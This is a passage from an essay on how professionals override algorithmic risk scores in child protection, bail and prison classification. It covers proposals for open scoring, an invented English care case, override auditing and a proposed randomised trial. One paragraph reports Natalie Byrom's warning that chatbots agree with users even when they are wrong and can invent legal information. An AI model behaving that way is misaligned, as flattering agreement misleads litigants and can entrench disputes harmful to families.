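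Coulthard and colleagues propose that everyone involved in a case should see the score and the facts behind it. Anyone who wanted to change the score would have to justify this to the others, and if they could not agree, someone independent would decide. They report no trial of this proposal, and note that research so far seems to cover only overrides by a single practitioner or organisation. Taylor declares an interest, having recently helped set up a company whose purposes include developing predictive analytics for health and social care.

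### The case for opening it up

The proposal is based on the poor record of professionals who override scores on their own. Coulthard and colleagues cite a study by Chappell and others in which staff were 33 percent more likely to raise the risk level of Black offenders, which kept them in custody longer. They also cite research in which staff who had to follow a score admitted changing the data they entered to get the result they wanted. A supervisor who approves overrides would miss this because the record shows no override, but a parent who could read the entries might notice it.

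A second assumption is that people with different interests notice different errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a council's files contain ten false entries that make scores too high and ten omissions that make scores too low. The social workers find three of each. The parents find five of the seven remaining false entries, because they know what happened at home, but they keep quiet about the omissions. Nine errors remain instead of 14, but seven of them make a child look safer than the child is. Somebody also has to search the file on the child's behalf. In English care cases, the child's guardian, who is independent of the council, does this.

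Coulthard and colleagues also assume that a score can be simple enough for everyone to understand. They illustrate this with a short points table, using made-up factors and figures, that predicts whether a family will be referred again within 24 months. They compare it with QRISK3, an online calculator that shows patients their ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. A patient can see how lower blood pressure would change the result and what treatment to expect. They suggest that a parent might one day check a score in the same way and see how close it is to the score at which professionals step in.

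The comparison is limited because a patient with a high QRISK3 score can refuse treatment, whereas a parent cannot refuse an investigation. A visible score could also discourage people from seeking help. If police visits for domestic violence add points, a mother who knows this may stop calling the police. Coulthard and colleagues do not discuss that risk, which would be worth measuring before any agency published its points table.

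### A disputed score in an English care case

The following case and risk score are invented. A council applies for a care order for Mia, who is 14 months old. The order would give the council parental responsibility for her and the power to place her away from home. The court can make the order only if Mia is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm because of the care she receives. The council files a score sheet that gives the source of every entry.

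| Fact | Points | Council's version | After the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier child protection plan | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three or more police visits for violence at home in two years | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three or more missed health appointments | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Child under two | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Half of the children in past families with 5 or 6 points came to serious harm within two years, compared with a quarter of those in families with 3 or 4 points.

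The mother's lawyer obtains the police records and finds that two of the three visits were to the flat upstairs. The judge agrees, so the total falls to 4 and the estimated risk falls from 50 percent to 25 percent. Anyone in the courtroom can redo the sum. This is a correction rather than an override because only an input to the formula changes.

The guardian then asks the judge to treat the risk as higher than the corrected score, for two reasons. The first is the missed appointments, which the judge rejects because the score already counts them. The second comes from a health visitor, who says a former partner of the mother's has begun staying at the flat. He once injured another child. The mother denies that he stays there. After hearing both witnesses, the judge believes the health visitor and makes an upward override.

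Deciding how far to raise the risk is harder. A risk of 25 percent means odds of 1 to 3. If such a partner is three times as common in families where serious harm follows as in otherwise similar families where it doesn't, the odds become even and the risk rises to 50 percent. But nobody at the hearing is likely to know whether the right figure is two, three or ten. The judge can explain why the risk is higher than the score without knowing how much higher.

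If the figure is three, the risk is back at the level the council gave, but for a different reason. The danger now comes mainly from one man, and the court might be able to keep him away while Mia stays at home. A supervisor who had read only the social worker's summary would probably have approved the original score without considering that option.

The judge still has to decide which order is best for Mia, and the score estimates only the risk to her at home. English courts must weigh the benefits and drawbacks of every realistic option, including the harm that life in care might do. Coulthard and colleagues hope that future tools will compare the risk at home with typical outcomes for similar children in long-term care.

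### Unproved allegations

Suppose the mother's lawyer also points out that the earlier child protection plan followed an allegation that was never proved. When an English family court decides what happened in the past, it treats an unproved allegation as false, a rule the House of Lords set out in *Re B* in 2008. A statistical score has no such rule, and past allegations can help predict future harm even if many were never proved. The 50 percent figure describes all families with 5 or 6 points, including those wrongly accused.

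If the judge removes the two points, Mia's family will be compared with a group it doesn't belong to, and the estimate may be too low. If the points stay, an allegation that the court would otherwise ignore will help to separate a mother from her child. Coulthard and colleagues accept that a score based on past referrals may be biased, but expect an open formula to make the source of the bias easier to identify. Identifying it in court wouldn't remove it, though, because the tool's developers would have to leave out unproved allegations from the start and accept any loss of accuracy.

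A score could also prejudice the judge. The social worker's evidence will describe the same missed appointments and police visits that produced the score, so a judge who also sees a high score may count them twice. A judge could avoid this by reaching a provisional view before seeing the score. But Douglas County's screening teams did this and mostly defended their first view, so the score might then make no difference.

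Challenging a score also takes time. English courts aim to finish care cases within 26 weeks, and a small child may spend that time in temporary care. The parties can keep the delay short by going through the score sheet beforehand and bringing only the disputed entries to the judge. In Mia's case, they would have disputed one of the four entries. In an emergency, the court could protect the child immediately and hear the challenge later.

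### Decisions the family does not know about

None of this would work at a hotline. Staff decide whether to investigate before anyone contacts the family, and a warning could give a violent parent time to hide evidence or pressure the child. Coulthard and colleagues suggest that people who refer a family could know its risk score before they speak to a call handler. A teacher who saw a high score might then think to mention that a parent's violent partner had died. But a low score might discourage a teacher from calling, and sensitive information about families would reach every school that asked for it.

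Letting the family review the decision afterwards would be more practical. Once an investigation ends, the agency could show the parents which facts went into the score and correct any that were wrong. This would not undo the investigation, but it would stop a false entry from raising the score if somebody reported the family again. The agency would need to time the review carefully. Allegheny County keeps the AFST score from its investigators, and if parents learned it during an investigation, the investigator probably would too.

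Reviews that depend on parents' complaints will uncover only mistaken upward overrides, which parents have every reason to contest. Parents have no reason to contest a downward override, even one that left their child in danger, and in most closed cases there is no guardian to contest it on the child's behalf.

Defendants are in a better position, because a bail hearing takes place in front of them. Where a pretrial officer can override the recommendation first, as in Virginia, the court could require the officer to give the judge and the defence the original recommendation, the new one and the reason for the change. A defence lawyer could then object that the officer had counted the same conviction twice, or give the court a telephone number missing from the file.

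Many defendants have no lawyer at their first bail hearing. Shamena Anwar, Shawn Bushway and John Engberg tested the effect of providing one in *The Impact of Defense Counsel at Bail Hearings* (2023), a field experiment in Allegheny County. When a public defender attended, judges used money bail and detention less, and defendants were no more likely to miss their next hearing, but rearrests for theft rose in the short term. The experiment shows that having a lawyer present can change the decision even in a very short hearing, though it did not test whether lawyers made better use of a risk score.

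A hotline could also have a duty advocate to read the file and argue the family's side. Without contacting the family, the advocate would lack the information that only the parents have, and that information is the main reason for involving parents. The advocate might still notice a wrong address or a fact that staff had counted twice.

### Lawyers, records and formulas

The proposal suits English care cases because, as Coulthard and colleagues note, lawyers represent all the parties. Lawyers are less common in private family cases, which are disputes between relatives, for example about where a child should live. Lisa Harker, director of the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, a research organisation, said in a March 2026 lecture that at least one party has no lawyer in four out of five of these cases. Harker (2026) added in *Improving children's lives* that people without lawyers may turn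 first to a chatbot, which can invent legal information they have no means of checking.

The Observatory later published a report by Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service, who warns that chatbots tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports Byrom's fear that this could make litigants who began in good faith intransigent. A parent with a score sheet and a chatbot might dispute every entry, including the true ones, whereas a lawyer would probably challenge only the entry that mattered.

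Parents also need the records behind the score. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* reports on a survey of 110 English councils in late 2025. Only 5 percent had technology that let parents or carers view their children's care records, and 14 percent let them add to those records. Parents can ask for copies by other means, but that takes longer, and a care case may be over before anyone finds a mistake.

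Even a complete record may be hard to check. More than half of the councils that used AI in children's services had Magic Notes, a tool made for social work. Social workers use tools of this kind to turn recorded conversations into notes, and The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) reports that the recordings are not kept. If the notes state that a mother admitted drinking every day and she denies having said it, her lawyer has no recording to check them against. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) describes a warning that these tools are already affecting the integrity of social workers' documents. Any mistake in the notes would also affect a risk score calculated from them.

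When a formula is secret, as in *Loomis*, a lawyer can dispute the inputs but not how much each one counts. Coulthard and colleagues therefore want only formulas that people can read. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. Rights for Children's *Bad decisions*, a campaign page, cites an exercise in which 160 teams tried to predict outcomes and the most complicated methods did no better than far simpler ones.

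The same page reports English tests published in 2020, in which the best model missed four out of five children at risk and "wrongly flagged" three out of five. The second figure must be a share of the children the model flagged, because a model that flagged three-fifths of the safe children and only one-fifth of those at risk would have done better with every answer reversed. On this reading most of the flags were wrong, so a lawyer who contested one would often have had a good case. It would also be fair to ask why a court should consider such a score at all.

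### What families have said

Some of the people affected want to do more than challenge individual scores. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Anna Brown and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families in the child welfare system, agency staff and service providers. Many were uneasy about algorithms largely because they already distrusted the system that would use them. Brown and colleagues suggest that more transparency and better communication would help. Brown's co-authors include the AFST's developers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan.

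In *Imagining New Futures beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), Logan Stapleton and colleagues also asked whether agencies should use such models at all. They ran seven workshops with 35 people who had been through the child welfare system or worked in it. Participants feared that predictive models would continue or worsen existing problems, and they proposed other uses of data and remedies that needed little or no technology.

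An explanation written by the agency may not reassure parents who distrust it. An independent person who can rule against the agency might, which is a point in favour of the Ulster proposal, but neither study tested this. People who object to any use of the score may also see a right to challenge it as a poor substitute for abolishing it.

In discussions reported on Transforming Society, a publisher's blog, British parents described records based on biased assumptions. Black parents were especially concerned about racial stereotypes, and one had challenged how staff portrayed the family. Parents also worried that models would predict problems a family would never have had. Correcting the records would address the first problem but not the second, because a model can wrongly flag a family even when every entry on file is true.

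There is little research to settle these questions. *Beware the algorithm* (Burke, Knowles and Ashworth, 2026) searched 5,393 records for empirical studies of predictive analytics in children's social care and found 37 that met its criteria.

### What the ethics reviews recommended

Allegheny County commissioned ethics reviews of its models. Coulthard and colleagues quote a 2017 analysis of the AFST, which argued that it would be ethically troubling not to use the most accurate prediction available, because staff already make decisions every day with the same imperfections. This supports having a score but does not settle who should be able to override it. But if the county has a duty to be accurate, it also has a duty to correct false inputs, which the family is often best placed to find.

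A later review, Veale's *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* (2019), covers a different model, which selects families with newborn babies to be offered voluntary help. It recommends that the county promise never to use this model to start investigations. Veale thinks coercive uses need more careful consideration than voluntary ones, because opening an investigation uses the power of the state against a private citizen, even if an algorithm only partly informs the decision. By that standard, the AFST needs stronger safeguards than the model Veale reviewed.

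Veale also recommends a second route into the programme, based on clinical judgment, for families whom the model misses, and considers letting families apply for an assessment themselves. This would in effect let parents override the score, by declining help after a high score or asking for it after a low one. This is safe because the score leads only to an offer. When a score leads to an investigation or a care order, letting parents decide alone would put some children in danger, so they can have only a right to challenge.

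Sharing a score reduces privacy. Veale notes that if only high-scoring families receive a service, anyone who knows that a family receives it can infer the score, and some families might refuse help for that reason. The problem is worse in court. If the score draws on a mother's psychiatric history, showing the inputs to every party reveals that history to the father. A judge could limit who sees which records, but the father's lawyer can't fully test the score without seeing the records it uses.

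In England, an ethics review of machine learning by What Works for Children's Social Care (2020) recommended meaningful consultation with the people affected and, wherever possible, their informed consent. Consent is unlikely to work for a score that helps decide whether to investigate, because the parents who pose the greatest danger could refuse.

### The English debate in 2026

English councils have adopted AI faster than the government has tracked it. In *AI and Technology in Children's Social Care* (2026), a call for evidence that ran from March to May, the Department for Education admits it has "limited information" about how councils use these tools. It asked councils whether they had consulted citizens before adopting the tools, but invited answers only from councils and other organisations that provide services.

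In the Local Government Association's survey, 79 percent of councils used AI in children's services, but 4 percent had an AI strategy specifically for those services. The most common tools were general assistants and note-taking software, not risk scores. Only a third of councils had data or technology staff who regularly used statistical analysis such as regression. Many councils would therefore struggle to explain a predictive model to a parent's lawyer or judge whether the lawyer's objection was sound.

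Professionals have mostly argued that they should keep the decision themselves. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) describes meetings with hundreds of social workers, managers and data specialists, who strongly agreed that professional judgment must remain central. A council could meet that demand by letting one social worker override a score in private. Harker doubts that human oversight is enough, because past decisions put racial and other biases into the data, and the people overseeing the system may share them. Harker also asked who speaks for children and families in the debate, and could name only a few organisations. The barrister Baljinder Bath warned in July that careless use of predictive AI could particularly harm marginalised groups, according to *Predictive AI in children's social care* (2026), a notice from Bath's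 chambers, 4PB.

According to Hilborne, Byrom's report on who owns the technology, *Delegated by default?*, found that the government and the courts service increasingly rely on private companies to build and run digital services that the state once aimed to own, and that the rules have not kept up. Independent evidence about the tools is also scarce. Holli Sargeant of the University of Cambridge counted 45 AI tools in use or development across civil and family justice and advice services, only seven of which had any public evaluation, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*.

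Few of these tools produce risk scores, but private ownership would matter more for those that do. If a company keeps its formula and test results confidential, a council may be unable to give them to a parent's lawyer even if it wants to. A council that wants families to be able to challenge a score would have to put disclosure into the contract before buying the tool, along with permission to recalculate the score in front of a judge with a corrected input.

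## How can overrides be checked afterwards, and should the results decide who keeps the power?

Parents and defence lawyers contest overrides that hurt them or their clients, but hardly anyone complains when staff wrongly close a report about a child in danger. To find both kinds of mistake, an agency has to look for them itself or let outsiders look. Counting overrides and collecting the reasons for them takes little work and can reveal that something is wrong. Finding out whether the overrides were right takes more work, because someone has to follow up the cases or judge them again.

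### Reasons and reason codes

A guide from the Annie E. Casey Foundation advises juvenile detention centres to print a checklist of override reasons on the scoring form, with a space for the supervisor's signature. The reasons should be specific enough for a reader to check, such as "minor threatens to harm others if released" rather than the vague "minor is a danger to others". The guide also suggests separate boxes for parents whom staff could not find, parents who could not come at once, and parents who refused. If staff mostly tick the first box, they may need to try harder to reach parents.

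Managers learn little from override reason codes if staff avoid using them. In Nebraska, 1,191 young people went into detention between September 2013 and August 2014, although 578 of them had scores in the release range, according to the advocacy group Voices for Children. Officers recorded the reason as "other" for 65.8 percent of these overrides, and most often added that the young person might be a flight risk. Detention scores commonly include missed court dates already, so some officers may have counted the same facts twice, which a manager who read only the codes would have missed.

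Kentucky had even less information for judging its overrides. Its child protection investigators use a version of SDM that recommends what to do with each case. In 2023 they departed from the recommendation in 25,845 of 35,405 cases, or 73 percent, according to a 2024 review by the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission. Asked why, the department gave the reviewers six general reasons but didn't link any of them to specific cases. One was that the family's structure had changed, which could well alter the risk. Others were that the family had declined services or that its risk factors could never change, which may explain why the department did nothing but don't make a child safer.

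A more useful record would state the new fact behind the override, its source, and whether it changes the risk or only the action to take. A reviewer could then spot reasons that are irrelevant or already counted in the score. But the reviewer would still depend on the worker's own account, and a worker who overrode the score out of fear of blame is unlikely to write that down.

### Why a normal rate proves little

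*Findings in Prison Classification and Risk Assessment*, a brief from the US National Institute of Corrections, states that discretionary overrides should occur for 5 to 15 percent of classified prisoners. The reasoning is probably that a rate near zero suggests staff aren't using their judgment, while a high rate suggests that they disregard the score or that it fits the prisoners badly. This doesn't explain why the range should be 5 to 15 percent, since the right rate depends on how often the score is wrong and how often staff can tell.

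In the next table, three invented workers each handle 1,000 cases. The score is wrong in 200 of each worker's cases, so a worker who never overrode it would leave 200 errors.

| Worker | Overrides | Warranted | Unwarranted | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 80 | 20 | 140 |
| Ben | 100 | 20 | 80 | 260 |
| Cara | 250 | 150 | 100 | 150 |

A manager who enforced the 5 to 15 percent range would question Cara but not Ben, even though Cara's overrides remove 50 errors and Ben's add 60.

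The range also covers only discretionary overrides, so an agency has to count policy overrides separately. The University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Snapshot analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's prison population* reports that, in one group of 688 prisoners in February 2024, 65 percent had scores for Level I, the lowest, but the state had placed only 4 percent there. At least 417 of the 688 were not at the level their score indicated. A few policy rules could cause a gap like that. *Objective Prison Classification*, a guide from the same federal institute, gives the example of a rule that bars anyone with more than two years left to serve from minimum security. If such rules explain New Mexico's gap, disciplining officers would not narrow it.

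A high override rate can also mean the agency needs a different score. Through the 1990s, American prison systems most commonly scored women on the same forms as men, and the guide describes them relying on discretionary overrides to correct the results. It recommends building and testing a separate form for women. Telling officers to override less would have left more women at custody levels that did not fit them.

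Agencies can change the rate by redefining what they count. Some detention centres do not count a young person as detained until four or six hours have passed. The Casey guide objects to long grace periods because a low-scoring youth who spent the night locked up would then be recorded as released.

### Comparing workers, directions and groups

In Kentucky, 24,176 of the 25,845 overrides, about 94 percent, closed a case for which SDM had recommended some further step. A reader who saw only the state's 73 percent might think staff were anxious about missing a harm, since most overrides elsewhere raise the risk level. Staff closed 5,018 cases in which the tool rated the child safe only with a safety plan, and 266 in which it rated the child unsafe and recommended removal. In many of the others, the tool may have recommended only a referral to services. Reporting the direction and size of each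 override would have separated these cases from the start.

Comparing individual workers requires many cases from each. If an office overrides 10 percent of scores, a typical worker with 50 cases could make from one to nine overrides by chance. Workers may also handle very different kinds of cases, so a manager should compare people whose cases are similar.

Comparing overrides across groups can reveal that a reason for overriding is harmful, even if every worker applies it honestly. Multnomah County, Oregon, once used a 12-point risk scale that added seven points for a young person with "no known community ties". Monitoring showed that this fell heavily on Latino youths who were reluctant to disclose where their undocumented parents lived. The county cut the item to three points and kept monitoring its effect. The item was part of the score, but an override reason could do the same harm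 and be detected in the same way.

None of these comparisons shows whether the overrides were right, but an agency can test this with Meehl's check against what happened later. McCafferty's *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* reports such a check for a statewide sample of young people in Ohio. The risk levels predicted reoffending both before and after staff adjusted them, but the original levels predicted it better. An agency that keeps both levels could repeat the test every year, although the average result could hide a few workers whose overrides help.

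### Blind second review

A second reviewer can judge a case even if nobody will ever know how it would have turned out. The agency would draw a random sample of cases, hide the original decision and everything that happened later, and ask an experienced colleague to decide each case from the file. The outcome has to be hidden because a reviewer who knows that a child died may see warning signs in details that would otherwise look ordinary. *Objective Prison Classification* treats agreement between people judging the same case, which it calls reliability, as a condition for a valid system.

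The sample should include cases that nobody overrode, because a review limited to overrides can't find the ones that staff missed. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 cases a year and staff override 1,000 of the scores. Reviewers read 100 of the overrides and disagree with 30. They also read 100 of the 9,000 other cases and think staff should have overridden the score in five. Across the whole agency, that suggests 300 doubtful overrides and 450 missed ones.

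Reviewers also disagree with one another, so the agency should give some files to two of them. If the two reach different decisions on 20 percent of those files, a worker who differs from a reviewer on 20 percent disagrees no more often than reviewers do with each other.

The method works only if the files are good. In Florida, outside reviewers from Action for Child Protection reread 191 hotline assessments and found enough information for the screening decision in 75 percent. They rated information on the type of maltreatment highest, at 88 percent, and information on how the child was functioning lowest, at 61 percent. A second reader can't tell whether an override was sound if the hotline worker never asked about the child, or heard something decisive and didn't write it down. A reader who disagrees with the worker's decision should therefore ask the worker about it first.

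### Review from outside the agency

An agency's own staff may share its assumptions or be unwilling to embarrass it. In Kentucky, the legislature's researchers drew attention to the 73 percent override rate, although investigators' supervisors had authority over all of those cases. Courts could not have noticed, because a judge is involved only if the department asks to remove a child. But the researchers could not tell how many of the case closures were mistakes, and the department had no formal policy for evaluating its tools. The commission recommended regular evaluations, a review of every case in which a supervisor had overridden the tool, and a progress report by October 2025.

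The state's next study, the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted on 8 October 2026, did not follow this up. It concerns the earlier decision about which reports to investigate, and covers the SDM intake tool and common criticisms, such as the failure to link repeated reports about the same child. Its three tables count reports by who made them and where the department sent them, but none counts overrides. Lawmakers had asked for a limited study that outlined the process and gave summary statistics, and it was not designed to test whether staff were right to depart from the tool.

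Kentucky also has a panel that reviews children's deaths and near deaths. It examined 72 deaths and 176 near deaths from 2025, according to WKYT's *Kentucky lawmakers hear review on 2025 child fatalities* (2026). The Kentucky Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee reports that all five agencies responded to the 21 recommendations in the panel's 2025 annual report, two of them late. But a panel that reviews only the worst cases cannot tell how many similar decisions ended well, so it is likely to favour caution.

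Press investigations have the same limitation. In *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk*, Ladd (2026) reports that dozens of children die or nearly die each year after the state has declined to investigate an earlier report about them. The state declined to investigate about 57,700 reports in 2023, so even 60 such children a year would be about one for every 1,000 declined reports. To judge whether staff should have recognised the danger, a reviewer would also have to read some of the declined reports that were not followed by a death or near-death.

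Outsiders also need access to the records. Kentucky's ombudsman used to work inside the agency it was supposed to review. After the legislature moved the ombudsman to the state Auditor's Office, the governor's administration tried to deny it access to the database of abuse and neglect cases, and the office had to sue.

### Does human oversight excuse bad scores?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan objects to relying on overrides as a safeguard at all. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasise that staff may use their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that they all depend on people catching an algorithm's mistakes, and that most research suggests people can't do so reliably.

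Green argues that these policies also do harm. They let an agency answer critics of a bad score by pointing to the staff who may override it. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the same staff, even though they had no say in designing the score. Green also criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that no human is really deciding. Staff could satisfy it by overriding more often, whether or not the scores were wrong.

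Green says agencies should improve an inaccurate score or stop using it. If a score leaves out something essential to the decision, they should add it or stop using the score. This second demand is too strict if it covers every fact that might be decisive, because every score leaves out some unusual facts of that kind. Read that way, it would forbid even scores that predict better than the professionals who use them.

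The best evidence that people can oversee a score comes from Allegheny County, where hotline staff compensated for many of the low scores caused by the software fault before the county repaired it. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study but cites another in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. The Allegheny case supports oversight by staff who can check the original records and have worked without a score, a much narrower form of oversight than most of the policies assume.

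Green proposes that an agency publish a written justification before it uses an algorithm for important decisions. The justification would include evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the planned oversight works, and the agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. Kentucky's department would have struggled to meet this standard. The Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial could have offered real evidence, but only after its staff had used the score.

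The main difficulty with Green's proposal is that an agency cannot know how its own staff will use a score until some of them have tried it. Without evidence, Green's rule would leave staff to decide unaided, which is safer only if they decide well that way. Allowing a limited trial, with approval for wider use depending on the results, would keep most of the protection Green wants.

### Should a good record earn the power to override?

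In the study by Angelova and colleagues, about one bail judge in ten beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court might improve both by letting only those judges override it.

It is difficult to identify the judges who do better than the algorithm. The 62 judges each decided an average of about 610 cases in three and a half years and released about 500 people. A misconduct rate based on 500 people has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is as large as the stronger judges' average advantage over the algorithm. Even a fairly accurate test would pass many judges who do worse than the algorithm. Suppose a court tests 100 judges, ten of whom are better than the algorithm. If the test passes eight of those ten and one in ten of the other 90, 17 judges get the power to override, nine of whom do worse than the algorithm.

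Hotline workers would need long records too. An agency would have to follow up about 150 overrides to tell a worker who is right in 60 percent of them from one who is right in half. A worker who overrides one score in ten would have to handle 1,500 cases to reach that number. Some outcomes are also missing, and the bail researchers' method of estimating them requires many judges with similar defendants. A court with three judges could not use it, nor could an agency that gives its hardest cases to its best staff.

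Applying the idea to judges would also threaten their independence. Whoever chose the test would decide which outcomes matter, and could bind a judge to the score without hearing a defendant. Two defendants with the same record could appear before judges with different powers. Accuracy would be the wrong test at sentencing, where judges weigh more than risk. A sentencing judge who had to follow the score also could not honestly give the independent reasons that *Loomis* requires. A court could instead show judges their own results in private. An agency has more freedom with its employees, and might require a second signature only from workers with poor override records.

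Tying authority to results would also give staff a reason to stop overriding. A worker who made five correct overrides and let 195 wrong scores stand would have a perfect override record. Ana, in the earlier table, was right in only 80 percent of her overrides but left 55 fewer errors. A fair record would have to count the wrong scores a worker accepted. Blind review of cases nobody overrode is one way to estimate that number.

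Workers who lost the power to override scores would need a way to earn it back. They could record the overrides they would have made, but these would not take effect. This would fill in some of the missing outcomes, because a defendant whom an officer wanted to detain would go free and the court would see what happened. But if the officer was right, someone might suffer a harm that the override would have prevented.

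### A trial of one person, two people and a team

An agency choosing an override rule needs to compare results under different rules, but track records only allow it to compare people. Comparing the years before and after a change gives weak evidence. For example, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared Allegheny referrals from 2015 and 2016 with others from 2019 to 2021, and could not fully separate the effect of the updated score from other policy changes or from Covid.

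In one possible randomised trial at a child protection hotline, every screener has the same score, default and records, and writes down an initial decision. The software then randomly assigns the family to one of three groups. In the first, the screener's decision stands. In the second, an override needs a supervisor's agreement. In the third, a team of five decides. The supervisor and team members write down their own views before discussing the case. Families who are reported again stay in the same group, which avoids the mixing that weakened the Douglas County trial. The trial excludes emergencies and reports that the law requires staff to investigate.

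The main outcome should be measured with data from outside the agency, such as hospital treatment for an injury within two years. Removal from home is less suitable because it depends partly on the agency and is rare among closed reports. In Allegheny County's later period, fewer than 1 percent of these reports led to a removal within 180 days. The researchers should also count delays, staff hours and investigations that find nothing, and compare the results by race.

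The trial would have to be large, because the first two groups differ only when a screener wants to override the default. Suppose that happens for one child in ten, and that 10 percent of these children would later need hospital treatment for an injury. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 5 percent, the trial would need about 430 such children in each group, or about 13,000 children in all. Allegheny could enrol that many in about a year, since it received referrals for roughly 20,000 children in 17 months. Detecting a fall to 8 percent would take 96,000 children and nearly seven years, so several counties would have to take part. Because siblings tend to have similar outcomes, the trial would need even more children than these estimates.

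The researchers would need to follow the other children too, because a team might override a default that the screener had accepted. Screeners would write their initial decision without knowing the family's group, so the trial could not measure how much an approval rule discourages them from proposing overrides. Randomly assigning whole offices to one arrangement or the other could measure that, but it would take many offices.

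The law may rule out some of the groups, as in Colorado, where teams must decide. Officials may also be reluctant to remove a supervisor's check from a third of families, and a child's death in that group could end the trial whether or not removing the check caused it. An independent board could agree on stopping rules before the trial began.

Probation may be an easier place to start, because people at every risk level usually remain in the community, where police can arrest them. A probation service could require a supervisor to approve overrides by a random half of its officers, then compare how well the two groups' final risk levels predict rearrest. Researchers would still have to account for the effect of closer supervision on arrests.
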